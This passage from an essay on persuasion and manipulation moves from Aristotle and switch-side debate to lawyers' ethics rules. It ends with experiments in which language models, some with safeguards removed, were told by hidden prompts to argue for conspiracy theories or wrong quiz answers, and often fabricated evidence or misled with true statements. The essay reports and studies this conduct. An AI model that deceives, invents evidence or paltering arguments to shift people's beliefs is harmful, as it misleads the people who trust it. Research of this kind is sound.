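If Dow is right that rhetoric proper is a skill in reasons, Aristotle can answer the problem of the cook. But the speaker's purpose would still be an open question. Gorin's politician could give voters excellent grounds for conviction while caring only about their votes. Garver thinks that confining speakers to argument does not make them behave better, because they can still use it to prove opposites. He writes that "art and virtue are distinct masters" and notes that Aristotle himself calls some methods both highly artful and highly unfair.

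### The natural strength of truth

Aristotle expected a speaker equally skilled on both sides to succeed more often when arguing for the truth. The art can be used equally for either side, but he says that what is true is "practically always" easier to prove and easier to believe. He thinks people have a good enough instinct for the truth and usually arrive at it. When a court reaches the wrong decision, he therefore blames the speakers who argued badly for the truth.

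In Aristotle's account, the advantage of arguing for the true side comes from the facts and the audience. This seems to support the premise that a persuader guided by reasons would do better when arguing for that side, but a sophist who happened to be defending a true claim would have the same advantage.

Aristotle could explain a speaker's equal success on both sides without assuming anything about the speaker's purpose. The speaker may have argued the true side poorly, or the audience may be at fault, since Aristotle says that jurors often listen for their own satisfaction and surrender to the speakers instead of judging between them.

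Aristotle offers little support for his optimism beyond the claim about instinct, and Gorgias's contest with the doctor seems to count against that optimism. Aristotle could reply that the doctor lost because he was a poor speaker, and that a doctor as eloquent as Gorgias would have won. His claim would then be that truth has an advantage when skill is equal, which modern experimenters have tried to measure. But Aristotle does not judge rhetoric by its results. An orator can find every available means of persuasion and still lose, just as a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never recover.

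### Quintilian's good man

Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the first century AD, defines the orator as a good man skilled in speaking, and he denies that a bad man can be one. The definition appears in the last book of his *Institutio Oratoria*. Hill places him in a tradition of teachers, going back to the sophist Protagoras, who claimed to teach morality along with rhetoric. Gorgias made the same claim when Socrates pressed him. Aristotle could avoid this claim because he treated rhetoric as a tool of other studies, such as politics, where students would learn about right and wrong.

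Quintilian's claim that only a good man can be an orator is partly a decision about how to use the word "orator". If an eloquent scoundrel won every case in Rome, Quintilian could refuse to call him an orator, but the scoundrel would still have the skill. The jurors could not tell from his victories whether he deserved the title. Quintilian also wants his good man to study how to defend falsehoods, partly so that he can expose them, and allows that a good man defending a client may sometimes have reason to keep the truth from the judge.

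## Debaters and lawyers who argue an assigned side

Quintilian relied on the orator's character to keep rhetoric honest. Debating tournaments and modern courts rely on it less. A debater may learn her side fifteen minutes before she speaks, and a lawyer argues for whichever party hired him. Both train for years to win from either side, and people often admire them for it. In *To the Debaters*, Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, praised teams that could argue opposite sides of a question about income tax and "make both appear right to learned judges". It took their success as a sign that they had mastered the subject, though it complained of being left in doubt about whether an income tax was right or wrong.

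Debaters and lawyers who argue an assigned side are awkward cases for the argument from equal persuasiveness because they closely resemble the model in the chemtrails experiment. Someone else picks the side, the persuader tries to win, and years of training have rewarded success on both sides. If the argument were sound, every good debater would be a manipulator. Anyone who finds that absurd has to explain how debaters differ from the model. Aristotle's answer, that it depends on the speaker's purpose, doesn't help much here, since a debater's purpose is usually to win.

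### Debating both sides

American college debaters argue about a national topic, called a resolution. At a tournament, each team defends the resolution in half of the preliminary rounds and attacks it in the other half, whatever its members think. Debaters call this switch-side debating.

In 1954 the debate topic was whether the United States should recognise the communist government of China. Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against supposed communists was only just losing force. Greene and Hicks recount in *Debating Conviction* that the military academies at West Point and Annapolis refused to debate the resolution, as did a group of teachers' colleges and some colleges in Virginia. Some people feared that speaking for recognition would make students more open to communist propaganda, and the academies did not want cadets in uniform to oppose American foreign policy. At least one director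 of debate avoided the affirmative side because he feared that people would mistake his students for communist sympathisers and perhaps investigate them.

In 1957, Richard Murphy objected that debate was a form of public speaking and that a "public statement is a public commitment", so a student who argued regardless of her beliefs was breaking a basic rule of public speaking. Tournaments made this worse by requiring students to argue this way, so a student with firm convictions about China had to argue against them or not compete. Murphy's objection had little to do with communism.

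Defenders of the practice replied that debate was a laboratory in which students could safely try out arguments and beliefs, rather like Frankfurt's bull sessions. This is a good reply as long as everyone in the room knows that the sides are assigned. A tournament judge knows that the schedule decided who would speak for recognising China, and will not assume that the speaker believes the speech. But an outsider might well assume so, and the nervous director of debate was right to worry about that. Murphy's rule seems right for audiences who think the speaker means it.

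Dennis Day replied more boldly. He argued that the danger to democracy came from people with too much conviction, and that the best remedy was to make students argue against their own views. They would learn to put other people's convictions into words and become committed to debate itself as the way to make decisions. Such a student cares about more than winning, because she wants a procedure in which good arguments prevail in the long run. But she may still choose every argument in a given round because she thinks it will win.

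Greene and Hicks criticised Day's position in a 2005 article, "Lost Convictions". They argued that it shifted conviction from the speaker's beliefs to the procedure, and that during the Cold War this helped Americans treat debate as proof of their country's exceptional freedom. They also compared debaters to educated professionals who claim authority because they can stand back from their own opinions. People have to learn this detachment, and few get the training, so it works as a mark of social class. Greene and Hicks object that the detachment restricts the kinds of democratic politics that debate can promote, but they do not conclude that debaters should argue only for what they believe.

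English and colleagues answered that debating both sides breaks down "us versus them" thinking and protects people against fundamentalism. Greene and Hicks replied that this confuses conviction with fundamentalism. They are right that a person can hold a firm view about China without being a fanatic. But they criticize what debating does to students and public life, and they say little about the person the debater is trying to persuade. Their critique could be entirely correct without showing that any debater had manipulated a judge. Meanwhile, debaters had begun to quote Greene and Hicks's article in their rounds, and The 3NR, a debating website, offered responses to it in a post titled *Defending Switch-Sides Contest Debating*.

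### The coach and the competitor

Switch-side debating is often defended as a way of teaching. A coach who makes a student argue for recognising China one week and against it the next wants her to discover what can be said for each side. Mitchell, in *Switch-side debating meets demand-driven rhetoric of science*, describes American government agencies that use structured debates for a similar purpose when assessing intelligence and planning policy. He connects these debates with *dissoi logoi*, Protagoras's name for airing several sides of a difficult question to stimulate critical thinking. The people who organise these exercises want them to reveal reasons, so they are not indifferent to reasons in Klenk's sense.

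A student in a tournament final may aim to win instead. Suppose she has time for only one of her two remaining arguments. The better one is hard to follow. The other is weak but includes a joke like one the judge laughed at that morning. If she chooses the weak argument because it will win, she is a manipulator on Klenk's definition, regardless of what her coach hoped she would learn.

Debaters are therefore a less clear counterexample than they first appear. Some probably choose arguments to show the judge what the reasons are, and others choose whatever works, but we can't tell them apart by counting their wins on each side. Most people would be reluctant to condemn even the student with the joke. Klenk could say that she manipulates but does nothing wrong, while others would say that she doesn't manipulate at all. On either view, something about the tournament keeps her from being blamed,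 and it might not apply to a chatbot.

### What debaters come to believe

Murphy's complaint about insincerity and Day's hopes for detachment both suggest that a speaker can argue one way while still thinking another. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested how much debaters' opinions change when they argue an assigned side. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The debaters debated 19 motions on subjects such as immigration and the regulation of technology companies. For each motion, the organisers randomly assigned two teams to speak in favour and two against. The teams then had 15 minutes to prepare and could not do any research. Because the assignment did not depend on anyone's opinions, any later difference in opinion between the sides must come from the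 assignment or from chance.

The researchers asked about facts that would help one side. In a debate about whether to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement, for example, they asked how likely it was that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, a zone of passport-free travel. They paid for accuracy with lottery tickets. A debater who reported a probability of *r* per cent won a prize with probability

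1 − (R − r/100)²,

where R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A debater who thinks a statement is 70 per cent likely to be true has the best chance of winning if she reports 70, so exaggerating for the sake of her side would cost her money. The researchers also asked how likely each side was to win most of the debates going on in other rooms, and had the debaters divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

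At the start of the tournament, before they knew the motions, the two groups had the same beliefs. After the 15 minutes of preparation, debaters who had to argue for the motion were about 7 percentage points more inclined to believe facts that favoured it. They were also about 6 points more confident that the side in favour would win in the other rooms. The two groups' charity donations did not clearly differ until after the debate, and then only slightly.

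Hearing the other side for an hour hardly helped. Afterwards, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 5 points and the gap in confidence was about 8, and neither had changed by a statistically significant amount. The debaters had been listening, since those at the online tournaments could name more arguments for the opposing side than before (3.5 on average, up from 2.8). Most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. Among debaters with above-average experience, the gap in factual beliefs was only about 4 points, against 10 for the rest, but experience did not reduce the gap in confidence.

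A shift of 7 points is far from a conversion, and the effects were on average about a fifth as large as those in the laboratory experiments that the researchers reviewed. The organisers choose motions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and the factual questions were obscure enough to leave room for doubt. A debater told to defend a flat earth would probably not start to believe in it. Still, these practised debaters did not keep their beliefs entirely separate from their speeches, even though they knew their sides had been assigned by a draw.

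A debater may therefore be a little more sincere when she speaks than Murphy feared. But because her side was assigned at random, her sincerity is no evidence about which side is right, and she may believe what she says partly because someone told her to say it. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters' beliefs shifted toward their assigned side partly because of the time they had spent on arguments for it, which suggests that they failed to allow for how one-sided their preparation had been. They were reasoning badly, but the arguments they had found did affect their own beliefs, so they were not simply using those arguments to persuade others. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side also got higher scores, so complete detachment may even be a handicap.

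The results give modest support to Day's hope for less dogmatic citizens. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched the motion were about 4.6 points more inclined to believe facts that favoured it, but afterwards the difference was only about 1.4 points. The debates seem to have weakened the debaters' existing political loyalties, while their loyalty to the sides the organisers had just assigned them stayed almost as strong.

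Arguing an assigned side probably affects lawyers' judgment too. In a 1993 laboratory experiment reviewed by Schwardmann and colleagues, 160 people took part in a fictitious trial. Those who argued against the defendant predicted that a judge would award about $14,500 more than the defendant's side predicted.

### What a lawyer may do for a client

The American Bar Association publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which American states base their own rules on. Under Rule 1.2(b), which Warner (2021) quotes in *The Role of Attorney Conscience*, representing a client is not an endorsement of the client's views or activities. This directly answers Murphy in the case of lawyers, because the profession has announced that a statement on a client's behalf is not a personal commitment.

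The American Bar Association's *Rule 3.4* (2019) forbids a lawyer at trial to give a personal opinion about whether a cause is just, a witness is credible or an accused person is guilty. He can argue that the evidence leaves room for doubt, but he cannot tell the jury that he believes his client. The rule makes sense if advocates tend to talk themselves into their clients' cases, because the jury would otherwise treat a belief the lawyer formed by doing his job as evidence. In the chemtrails conversation, GPT-4o did what this rule forbids when it endorsed the theory in its first message.

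A lawyer also needs some basis for the case he brings. The Missouri Supreme Court's version of Rule 3.1, *Meritorious Claims and Contentions* (1993), requires a basis in law and fact "that is not frivolous". A good-faith argument for changing the law satisfies the legal requirement. Criminal defense lawyers have more freedom and may make the prosecution prove every element of the crime, even if they have no alternative account of events.

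The most important limit is Rule 3.3, the Missouri Supreme Court's *Candor Toward the Tribunal* (1985). It prohibits a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court, or offering evidence that he knows to be false. He must correct any important false statement he has already made to the court. He must also point out binding legal authority that directly damages his client's position if the opposing lawyer overlooks it. Rule 3.4 prohibits him from falsifying evidence or helping a witness to testify falsely.

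The word "knowingly" limits the rule considerably. Under comments on the same rule published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, a lawyer may present evidence he reasonably believes to be false, provided he does not know that it is, although a court can infer from the circumstances that he knew. Some courts have gone further in criminal cases and required lawyers to let the accused testify even when the lawyer knows the testimony will be false. A lawyer also does not have to give the court an impartial account. He can emphasize the facts that help his client and generally leave the others for his opponent to bring up, which gives him plenty of room to palter. If he selects those facts only because they will sway the jury, he is a manipulator by Klenk's definition, even though he has not broken a rule.

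### The adversary system and its critics

Lawyers usually defend this freedom by pointing to the adversary system, in which each party presents its own case and a neutral court decides between them. The preamble to the American Bar Association's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers* says that when the other side is well represented, a lawyer can be a zealous advocate and still "assume that justice is being done". On this view, each side has a strong motive to find the reasons in its favour and the weaknesses in the other side's case. A court that hears both may learn more than it would from one speaker trying to be fair. Warner calls the result "attorney amorality" and defends it.

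This defence also suggests how Klenk's idea of function might apply. Suppose lawyers rely on documents and testimony because the rules exclude much else and an opponent will attack weak evidence. Their arguments might then have the function of revealing reasons to the court, even if the lawyers just want to win. Trials only partly fit this description, since a lawyer can still choose a witness because she cries easily.

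The defence assumes, however, that the opponent is well represented. According to the same preamble, poor people, and some who are not poor, cannot afford adequate legal help. A company's lawyer facing a tenant who has no lawyer therefore cannot rely on this defence to assume that justice is being done.

The philosopher David Luban raised a deeper objection in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988). He accepts that lawyers have an "adversary system excuse", but says that the excuse is only as strong as the case for the system. He doubts that anyone has shown that adversary trials find the truth better than trials in which the judge leads the inquiry. In his view, the system is worth keeping mainly because it does its job tolerably well and would be disruptive to replace. That is a good reason not to abolish it, but a weak excuse for a lawyer who, for example, destroys a truthful witness's reputation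 in a dispute over money. Luban makes an exception for criminal defence, because an accused person needs protection against the power of the state.

Arthur Applbaum, in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), rejects the idea that a professional role changes what a person is doing. If a lawyer tries to make a jury believe something he thinks is false, Applbaum would say that he is trying to deceive them, even if his profession calls it advocacy. One could reply that jurors know a lawyer's job is to argue for his client. When he says that the evidence is consistent with an accident, he invites them to consider a possibility and does not vouch for it. That reply seems right for closing speeches, but it doesn't help the lawyer who cross-examines an honest but nervous witness to make her look like a liar. He wants the jurors to form a false belief about her, and they may do so even though they know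 whose side he is on.

Luban and Applbaum object to particular things lawyers do to witnesses, jurors and opponents. Their objections do not depend on whether the lawyer would have been just as persuasive for the other side.

### Four conditions

Tournaments and trials have four features that might explain why their advocates seem less objectionable than the chemtrails model. The audience knows the advocate's role, an opponent answers, a judge decides after hearing both, and there are limits on how advocates may persuade. We can test how much each feature matters by removing it and keeping the others. Suppose a lawyer argues in court that waste from his client's factory did not pollute a village well, using genuine but carefully picked measurements.

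Now suppose he gives the same speech at a village meeting, pretending to be a worried resident. The measurements are still genuine, and the village council also hears from a campaigner against the factory before it votes. The villagers will assume that a neighbour chose those measurements because they were informative, so they will have less reason to ask what he left out. Most people would call this manipulation, and the only change is that nobody knows his role. To prevent a milder version of this confusion, an American Bar Association rule requires a lawyer acting as a neutral go-between to tell people without lawyers that he does not represent them, and to explain the difference in roles if they seem not to understand.

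Suppose the factory needs an urgent court order and the judge hears only its lawyer. She knows he is partisan, but she cannot find out about the measurements he left in his briefcase. The legal rules are different for such one-sided hearings. A version of Rule 3.3 from the North Dakota Courts requires the lawyer to tell the court every fact he knows that will enable it to make an informed decision, including those that hurt his client. This duty of candour can partly make up for the lack of an opponent.

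Removing the judge makes less difference. If both lawyers address the villagers and let them decide whether to drink the water, neither lawyer becomes a manipulator just because nobody gives a ruling. Election debates work in much the same way. The villagers might decide badly, some might go home before the second speech, and nobody can stop a lawyer who cheats. It seems to matter that someone hears both sides before deciding and that someone enforces the rules, but these need not be the same person.

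If the lawyer forged a laboratory report in court, he would be trying to deceive the jurors, even though they know his role and his opponent might expose the forgery. People who know that an advocate is partisan expect him to select evidence, but not to invent it. Banning falsehood would not be enough either, because he could win the case with a speech that contained only true statements and was designed to make the jurors despise the villagers for their religion.

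A disguise or forgery makes the lawyer's conduct manipulative or deceptive even when the other safeguards are in place. Selective argument is more dangerous when an opponent or judge is missing, but other arrangements can partly make up for that. An advocate can meet all four conditions and still not care whether he reveals reasons, so Klenk could still call him a manipulator. But his indifference is much less dangerous to the people he is trying to persuade, because others can supply what he leaves out and the rules forbid the worst methods.

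### A hidden brief and an open request

In the chemtrails experiment, GPT-4o met none of these conditions. Its prompt was hidden and allowed it to lie, it had no opponent, and the only person who could judge its arguments was the person it was trying to persuade. This would be just as objectionable if the model had been bad at arguing against the theory, so its equal success on both sides does not strengthen the objection.

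Instructing a model to use only accurate claims would restore some limits on how it argues, but if its prompt were hidden, it would still resemble the lawyer who posed as a resident. People often treat a chatbot as a general source of information, so they might mistake its selection of facts for a balanced one. Telling them which position the model is instructed to defend would address this more directly. The company running the chatbot could also provide an opponent, for example a second conversation with a model that argues the other side.

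A user who openly asks a chatbot for the best case for closing zoos knows what role it is playing, because she assigned it. She can also ask for the case against closing them, although she has to remember to do so. There is no separate judge, but the villagers managed without one. If the model answers with real considerations, it is doing roughly what a debating coach does when showing a student how to build a case. Its arguments could well have the function of revealing reasons even though they all support the same side. It might argue the opposite side just as well, and the user would probably welcome that.

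The limits on what methods an advocate may use matter most in this example. Models sometimes fabricate evidence, and if this one invented a study of stress in captive elephants, the user would be like a juror shown a forged report with no opposing lawyer to check it.

Knowing that the side was assigned may also protect her less than one would hope. The debaters whom Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed knew that their sides had been chosen by a draw, but their beliefs changed anyway. They had worked out their own arguments, so the result may not apply to someone who only reads a case. If the person who asked for the case posts it online without saying how she got it, her readers will see a one-sided argument they did not request and will not know that the side was assigned.

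## Whether language models persuade as well for false claims as for true ones

Organisers of debating tournaments choose motions that can be argued well from both sides, so a debater who wins from either side has not shown that she could win with a falsehood. Researchers have given language models harder tasks, such as persuading people that a conspiracy theory is true or that the wrong answer to a physics question is right. In several experiments, the models shifted people's beliefs about as much with false claims as with true ones, as the first premise of the argument from equal persuasiveness requires. But true claims were more persuasive when the model had to stick to accurate statements, and when the audience was already confident of the truth.

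### People who were unsure about a conspiracy theory

Costello and colleagues have revised the paper that reported the chemtrails conversation. The current version, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), adds a fourth study and covers 3,996 American adults.

In all four studies, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each of them to a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages, though they averaged four or five, and then rated the theory again. The studies had no control group, because earlier experiments had found essentially no change in people who talked to a model about something unrelated. An automated fact-check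 classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and only 2 per cent as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a false claim.

In Study 1, 1,092 people talked to the version of GPT-4o from which FAR.AI had removed nearly all the safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The shift was 1.53 points larger for the false side, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.95 to 4.01, where negative values favour the true side. A large average advantage for the true side is therefore unlikely.

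Large changes in belief differed more between the two groups. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory and 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Many people became somewhat more inclined to believe their theory, while a smaller number largely gave theirs up. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large shifts. But the scale could explain part of the gap, because participants started at about 55 on average, and someone who starts above 60 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by that much.

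Study 2 repeated the experiment with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offered to the public. The model's safeguards had almost no effect. It tried to persuade people in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was assigned to promote a theory. Belief rose by 11.9 points in that condition and fell by 12.9 when the model argued against a theory, and the difference was again not statistically significant. The chemtrails participant talked to this standard model.

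The model got similar results on both sides, but it made more false claims when arguing for the theories. In Study 2, 22.8 per cent of its checkable claims for the theories were false, compared with 4.5 per cent of its claims against them. It was allowed to invent evidence on both sides but did so much less when arguing against the theories. People who heard the false case did not seem to rate the model lower for this. In Study 1 they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.84 for the other group), reported hearing more that was new to them, and found the model more collaborative, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already half believed. Study 2 produced the same pattern. But when Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four studies in which the model argued as instructed, ratings were higher for the models that argued against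 the theories. The main text does not explain this reversal, so it is unclear which side people generally prefer listening to.

Afterwards, people who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the model might have used false information, and then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that rebutted its false claims. In Study 1 this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. The chemtrails participant ended at 10 per cent. In Study 4, the researchers also gave a corrective conversation to people who had heard the case against their theory, and these people kept their new doubts. So the two sides may persuade equally well at first but differ in their lasting effects once somebody checks the claims. The test was a little unfair to the false side, however, because the notice had already warned people not to trust it.

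### An instruction to stick to accurate claims

For Study 3, the researchers withdrew the permission to invent evidence and added a truth constraint, telling the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments on both sides. Among 818 participants, belief now rose by only 4.55 points when the model argued for a theory and fell by 10.98 points when it argued against one. The effect of arguing for the theories had shrunk by nearly two-thirds, while the effect of arguing against them had shrunk little or not at all.

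The model could evidently distinguish accurate claims from false ones to some extent, because the share of false claims in support of the theories fell to 5.9 per cent. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not. Often it started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to these conversations, but the conversations seem to account for less than half of the reduction in the effect. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still only 64 per cent of the standard model's effect without the constraint, so the accurate case was also weaker.

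This is the best evidence in the four studies that an honest persuader can argue more effectively for true claims than for false ones. However, Study 3 had no separate preregistration, and its participants, recruited separately from those in Study 2, were about eleven years younger on average. Even so, arguing for the theories had a much smaller effect on belief than in either earlier study, while arguing against them had about the same effect. It is hard to see why a younger sample would produce that combination.

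The constraint did not stop the model from misleading people, because it could still palter, or mislead with true statements, for example by picking out suggestive facts or leaving out their context. Someone promoting the theory that the moon landings were faked could truthfully say that NASA no longer has the original Apollo 11 recordings without mentioning that copies of the broadcast survive. A fact-checker who checks each claim in such a conversation may find nothing to correct, even though the conclusion is false. Costello and colleagues distinguish the truth of each claim from the truth of the conclusion that the claims support.

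Accuracy also mattered less within each study than the effect of the constraint might suggest. In the quarter of conversations where the case for the theory was most accurate, belief rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2, close to the overall averages. One possible reason is that the theories differed. The model has more true material to draw on when arguing for a theory about a real government cover-up than for a flat earth, and people may also find the cover-up theory easier to believe. Many of the most accurate conversations would then be about theories that were easier to argue for.

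Models seem to palter, or mislead without saying anything false, mainly when someone forbids them to lie. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined 3,563 conversations in which a human or a model had to argue for an assigned answer and could say anything. Only 1.4 per cent contained misleading statements but no false ones. The figure is uncertain because the human coders often disagreed about what counted as misleading, which also suggests that paltering is hard to police.

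### Four newer models

In Study 4, Costello and colleagues tested four of the most advanced models available at the time. The models had their makers' usual safeguards and permission to invent evidence. The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,272 people to one of the models and one of the two sides. Three of the models substantially changed people's beliefs in both directions.

| Model | Rise in belief when told to argue for the theory | Fall in belief when told to argue against it | Attempted to argue for the theory | False claims when told to argue for it |
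|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 94% | 82.1% |

Claude was more persuasive when arguing the false side, and Gemini when arguing the true side. The average effect across the three models was about 20 points in each direction, so the newer models were more persuasive than GPT-4o but no less balanced between true and false. A higher share of false claims did not obviously make a model more persuasive. Gemini had the highest share and the smallest effect when promoting the theories, although it also declined to promote them more often than the other two.

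OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by contrast, tried to promote the theory in only 21.4 per cent of the conversations where it was told to. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent and refused in most of the rest. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points among the people GPT-5.2 was supposed to convince, and only 3.6 per cent of its claims in these conversations were false.

GPT-5.2 would appear to have an overwhelming truth advantage in a table of average effects, mostly because it usually did not try to argue for the false side. It may have been as capable of doing so as the other models. The result does show that a capable model need not promote falsehoods on request, even when the instruction explicitly allows lying.

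People in Study 4 also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments for the true side had a much larger effect on what people would share. After people heard the case against a theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. Hearing the case for a theory from Claude or Grok raised the share who would publish a supporting post by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Gemini's effect was even smaller.

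The asymmetry appeared even among people whose private belief had not moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. For ethical reasons, nobody posted anything, so the results concern only what people said they would do. Still, they make it harder to treat a false claim's persuasiveness as a single quantity, since a model might be as good at getting people to believe a false claim as a true one but much worse at getting them to repeat it.

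Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction, while frequent users of AI and people with more education were somewhat more resistant. Political views made no reliable difference. The gap between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it was largest for the 9/11 attacks, at 38.7 points, and smallest for the alleged cover-up at Area 51, at 18.3. These differences concern how easily people were persuaded and do not by themselves give true claims an advantage. Women are a partial exception, because the case against a theory moved them about 4 points further than it moved men, but there was no clear difference between the sexes when a model argued for one.

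### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Participants in the conspiracy studies had nothing to lose by being wrong. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with money at stake. Most of the 1,242 people recruited online took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted during each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose their assigned answer.

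Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6 per cent of the time when it was right and 45.7 per cent of the time when it was wrong. That gap overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth, because many quiz takers would have chosen the right answer without persuasion. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. Compared with them, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones, so by this measure it was slightly more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers.

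That comparison isn't quite fair either. Without a persuader, people got about 30 per cent of the answers wrong, so a truthful persuader could correct only those, while a deceptive one could spoil the other 70 per cent. Claude corrected about 41 per cent of the errors (12.2 out of 29.8) and spoiled about 22 per cent of the right answers (15.1 out of 70.2). By this measure, it was clearly more persuasive when arguing for the truth. These are group averages and don't show how many individuals changed their minds, but they show that the result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Liu and colleagues warn that the high starting accuracy left less room for improvement, and they recommend using questions that people get right about half the time.

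(One would expect the rate at which people chose Claude's right answers, 88.6 per cent, to equal their accuracy in those cases, which was 82.4 per cent. The main text does not explain the difference. Using the higher figure would increase the truth advantage.)

The same adjustment does not produce a truth advantage in the conspiracy studies. In Study 1 it slightly favours the false side, because belief started at about 55 and so had 45 points to rise and 55 to fall.

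The human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points when they argued for right answers and lowered it by the same amount when they argued for wrong ones. Claude had a larger effect than the humans in both cases, and the gap was wider when it argued for wrong answers. A follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 found similar results. From a starting level of 75.3 per cent, the model raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for wrong ones.

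Over the ten questions, agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while agreement with its right answers did not decline significantly. DeepSeek showed the same pattern. Human persuaders did not lose influence when arguing for either right or wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also found that quiz takers who had remained at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time afterwards, down from 72.6 per cent. They had apparently noticed that Claude was unreliable and discounted its advice.

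### Advice to people who already feel sure

Jones and colleagues studied this kind of learning more directly, and also varied how sure people were initially. They wrote 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics and the rest about probability, logic or general knowledge. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when somebody moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. It goes down, because the rock displaces its own weight of water while in the canoe but only its own volume once it sinks. Only 19 per cent of the students in a preliminary test got this right.

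In the main experiments, participants answered all the questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 per cent. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. It built a record of good or bad advice in the first four conversations and always disagreed with the participant in the fifth.

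In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, an adviser that had been right all four previous times persuaded 95 per cent of them, one that had been right half the time persuaded 80 per cent, and one that had been wrong every time persuaded 61 per cent. Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who received no feedback. The rates were 90, 88 and 89 per cent respectively, so being wrong four times in a row did not measurably reduce an adviser's influence.

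In the fifth conversation, these students had discussed a question they were unsure about. In Experiment 3, 420 students instead discussed the question they had been most confident about and had answered correctly, and the adviser always defended the wrong answer. With feedback, a previously reliable adviser talked 67 per cent of students out of the right answer, and a previously unreliable one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the reliable adviser and 48 per cent for the unreliable one, and the difference was not significant.

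Feedback teaches people how reliable an adviser is, so it can reduce the influence of a model that is usually wrong. To test whether people find true claims more convincing without that knowledge, Jones and colleagues compared true and false advice in conversations where the adviser's record could not explain a difference. In the fifth conversation of Experiment 1, persuasion succeeded 76 per cent of the time for true answers and 82 per cent for false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experiment 2 found no advantage for true answers in this comparison either. But participants' average confidence on these questions was only 21 to 23 per cent, and they may not have known enough to tell a good argument from a bad one.

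Experiment 4 used questions on which participants were much more confident, at about 90 per cent. The advisers were either other participants or GPT-5. Human advisers succeeded in 65 per cent of the final conversations when arguing for the truth and in only 33 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded in 78 per cent when arguing for the truth and 63 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. The researchers had predicted that both would succeed more often when arguing for the truth, but the evidence for GPT-5 was only borderline.

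They then pooled 677 first and final conversations from the four experiments in which a model disagreed with the participant. Arguing for the truth made the model only about 1 percentage point more likely to succeed when the participant's initial confidence was 50 per cent, but about 17 points more likely when it was 90 per cent. Nearly all of this difference came from people who were right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the model's estimated chance of talking them out of the correct answer fell from 82 to 60 per cent. For people who started with a wrong answer, the model's chance of changing their minds fell only from 83 to 77 per cent.

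This pooled analysis was exploratory, so its exact effect sizes should be treated with some caution, but it fits the other results well. Costello and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were unsure about their theories, and we would now expect little or no truth advantage among such people. Their average results may not apply to someone who knows a lot about the moon landings and has never doubted them. They leave firm believers and sceptics for later work.

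For the same reason, the truth advantage may matter little in practice. Participants were at least 90 per cent confident in only 21 per cent of their initial answers, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong. People also tend to consult chatbots about things they don't know.

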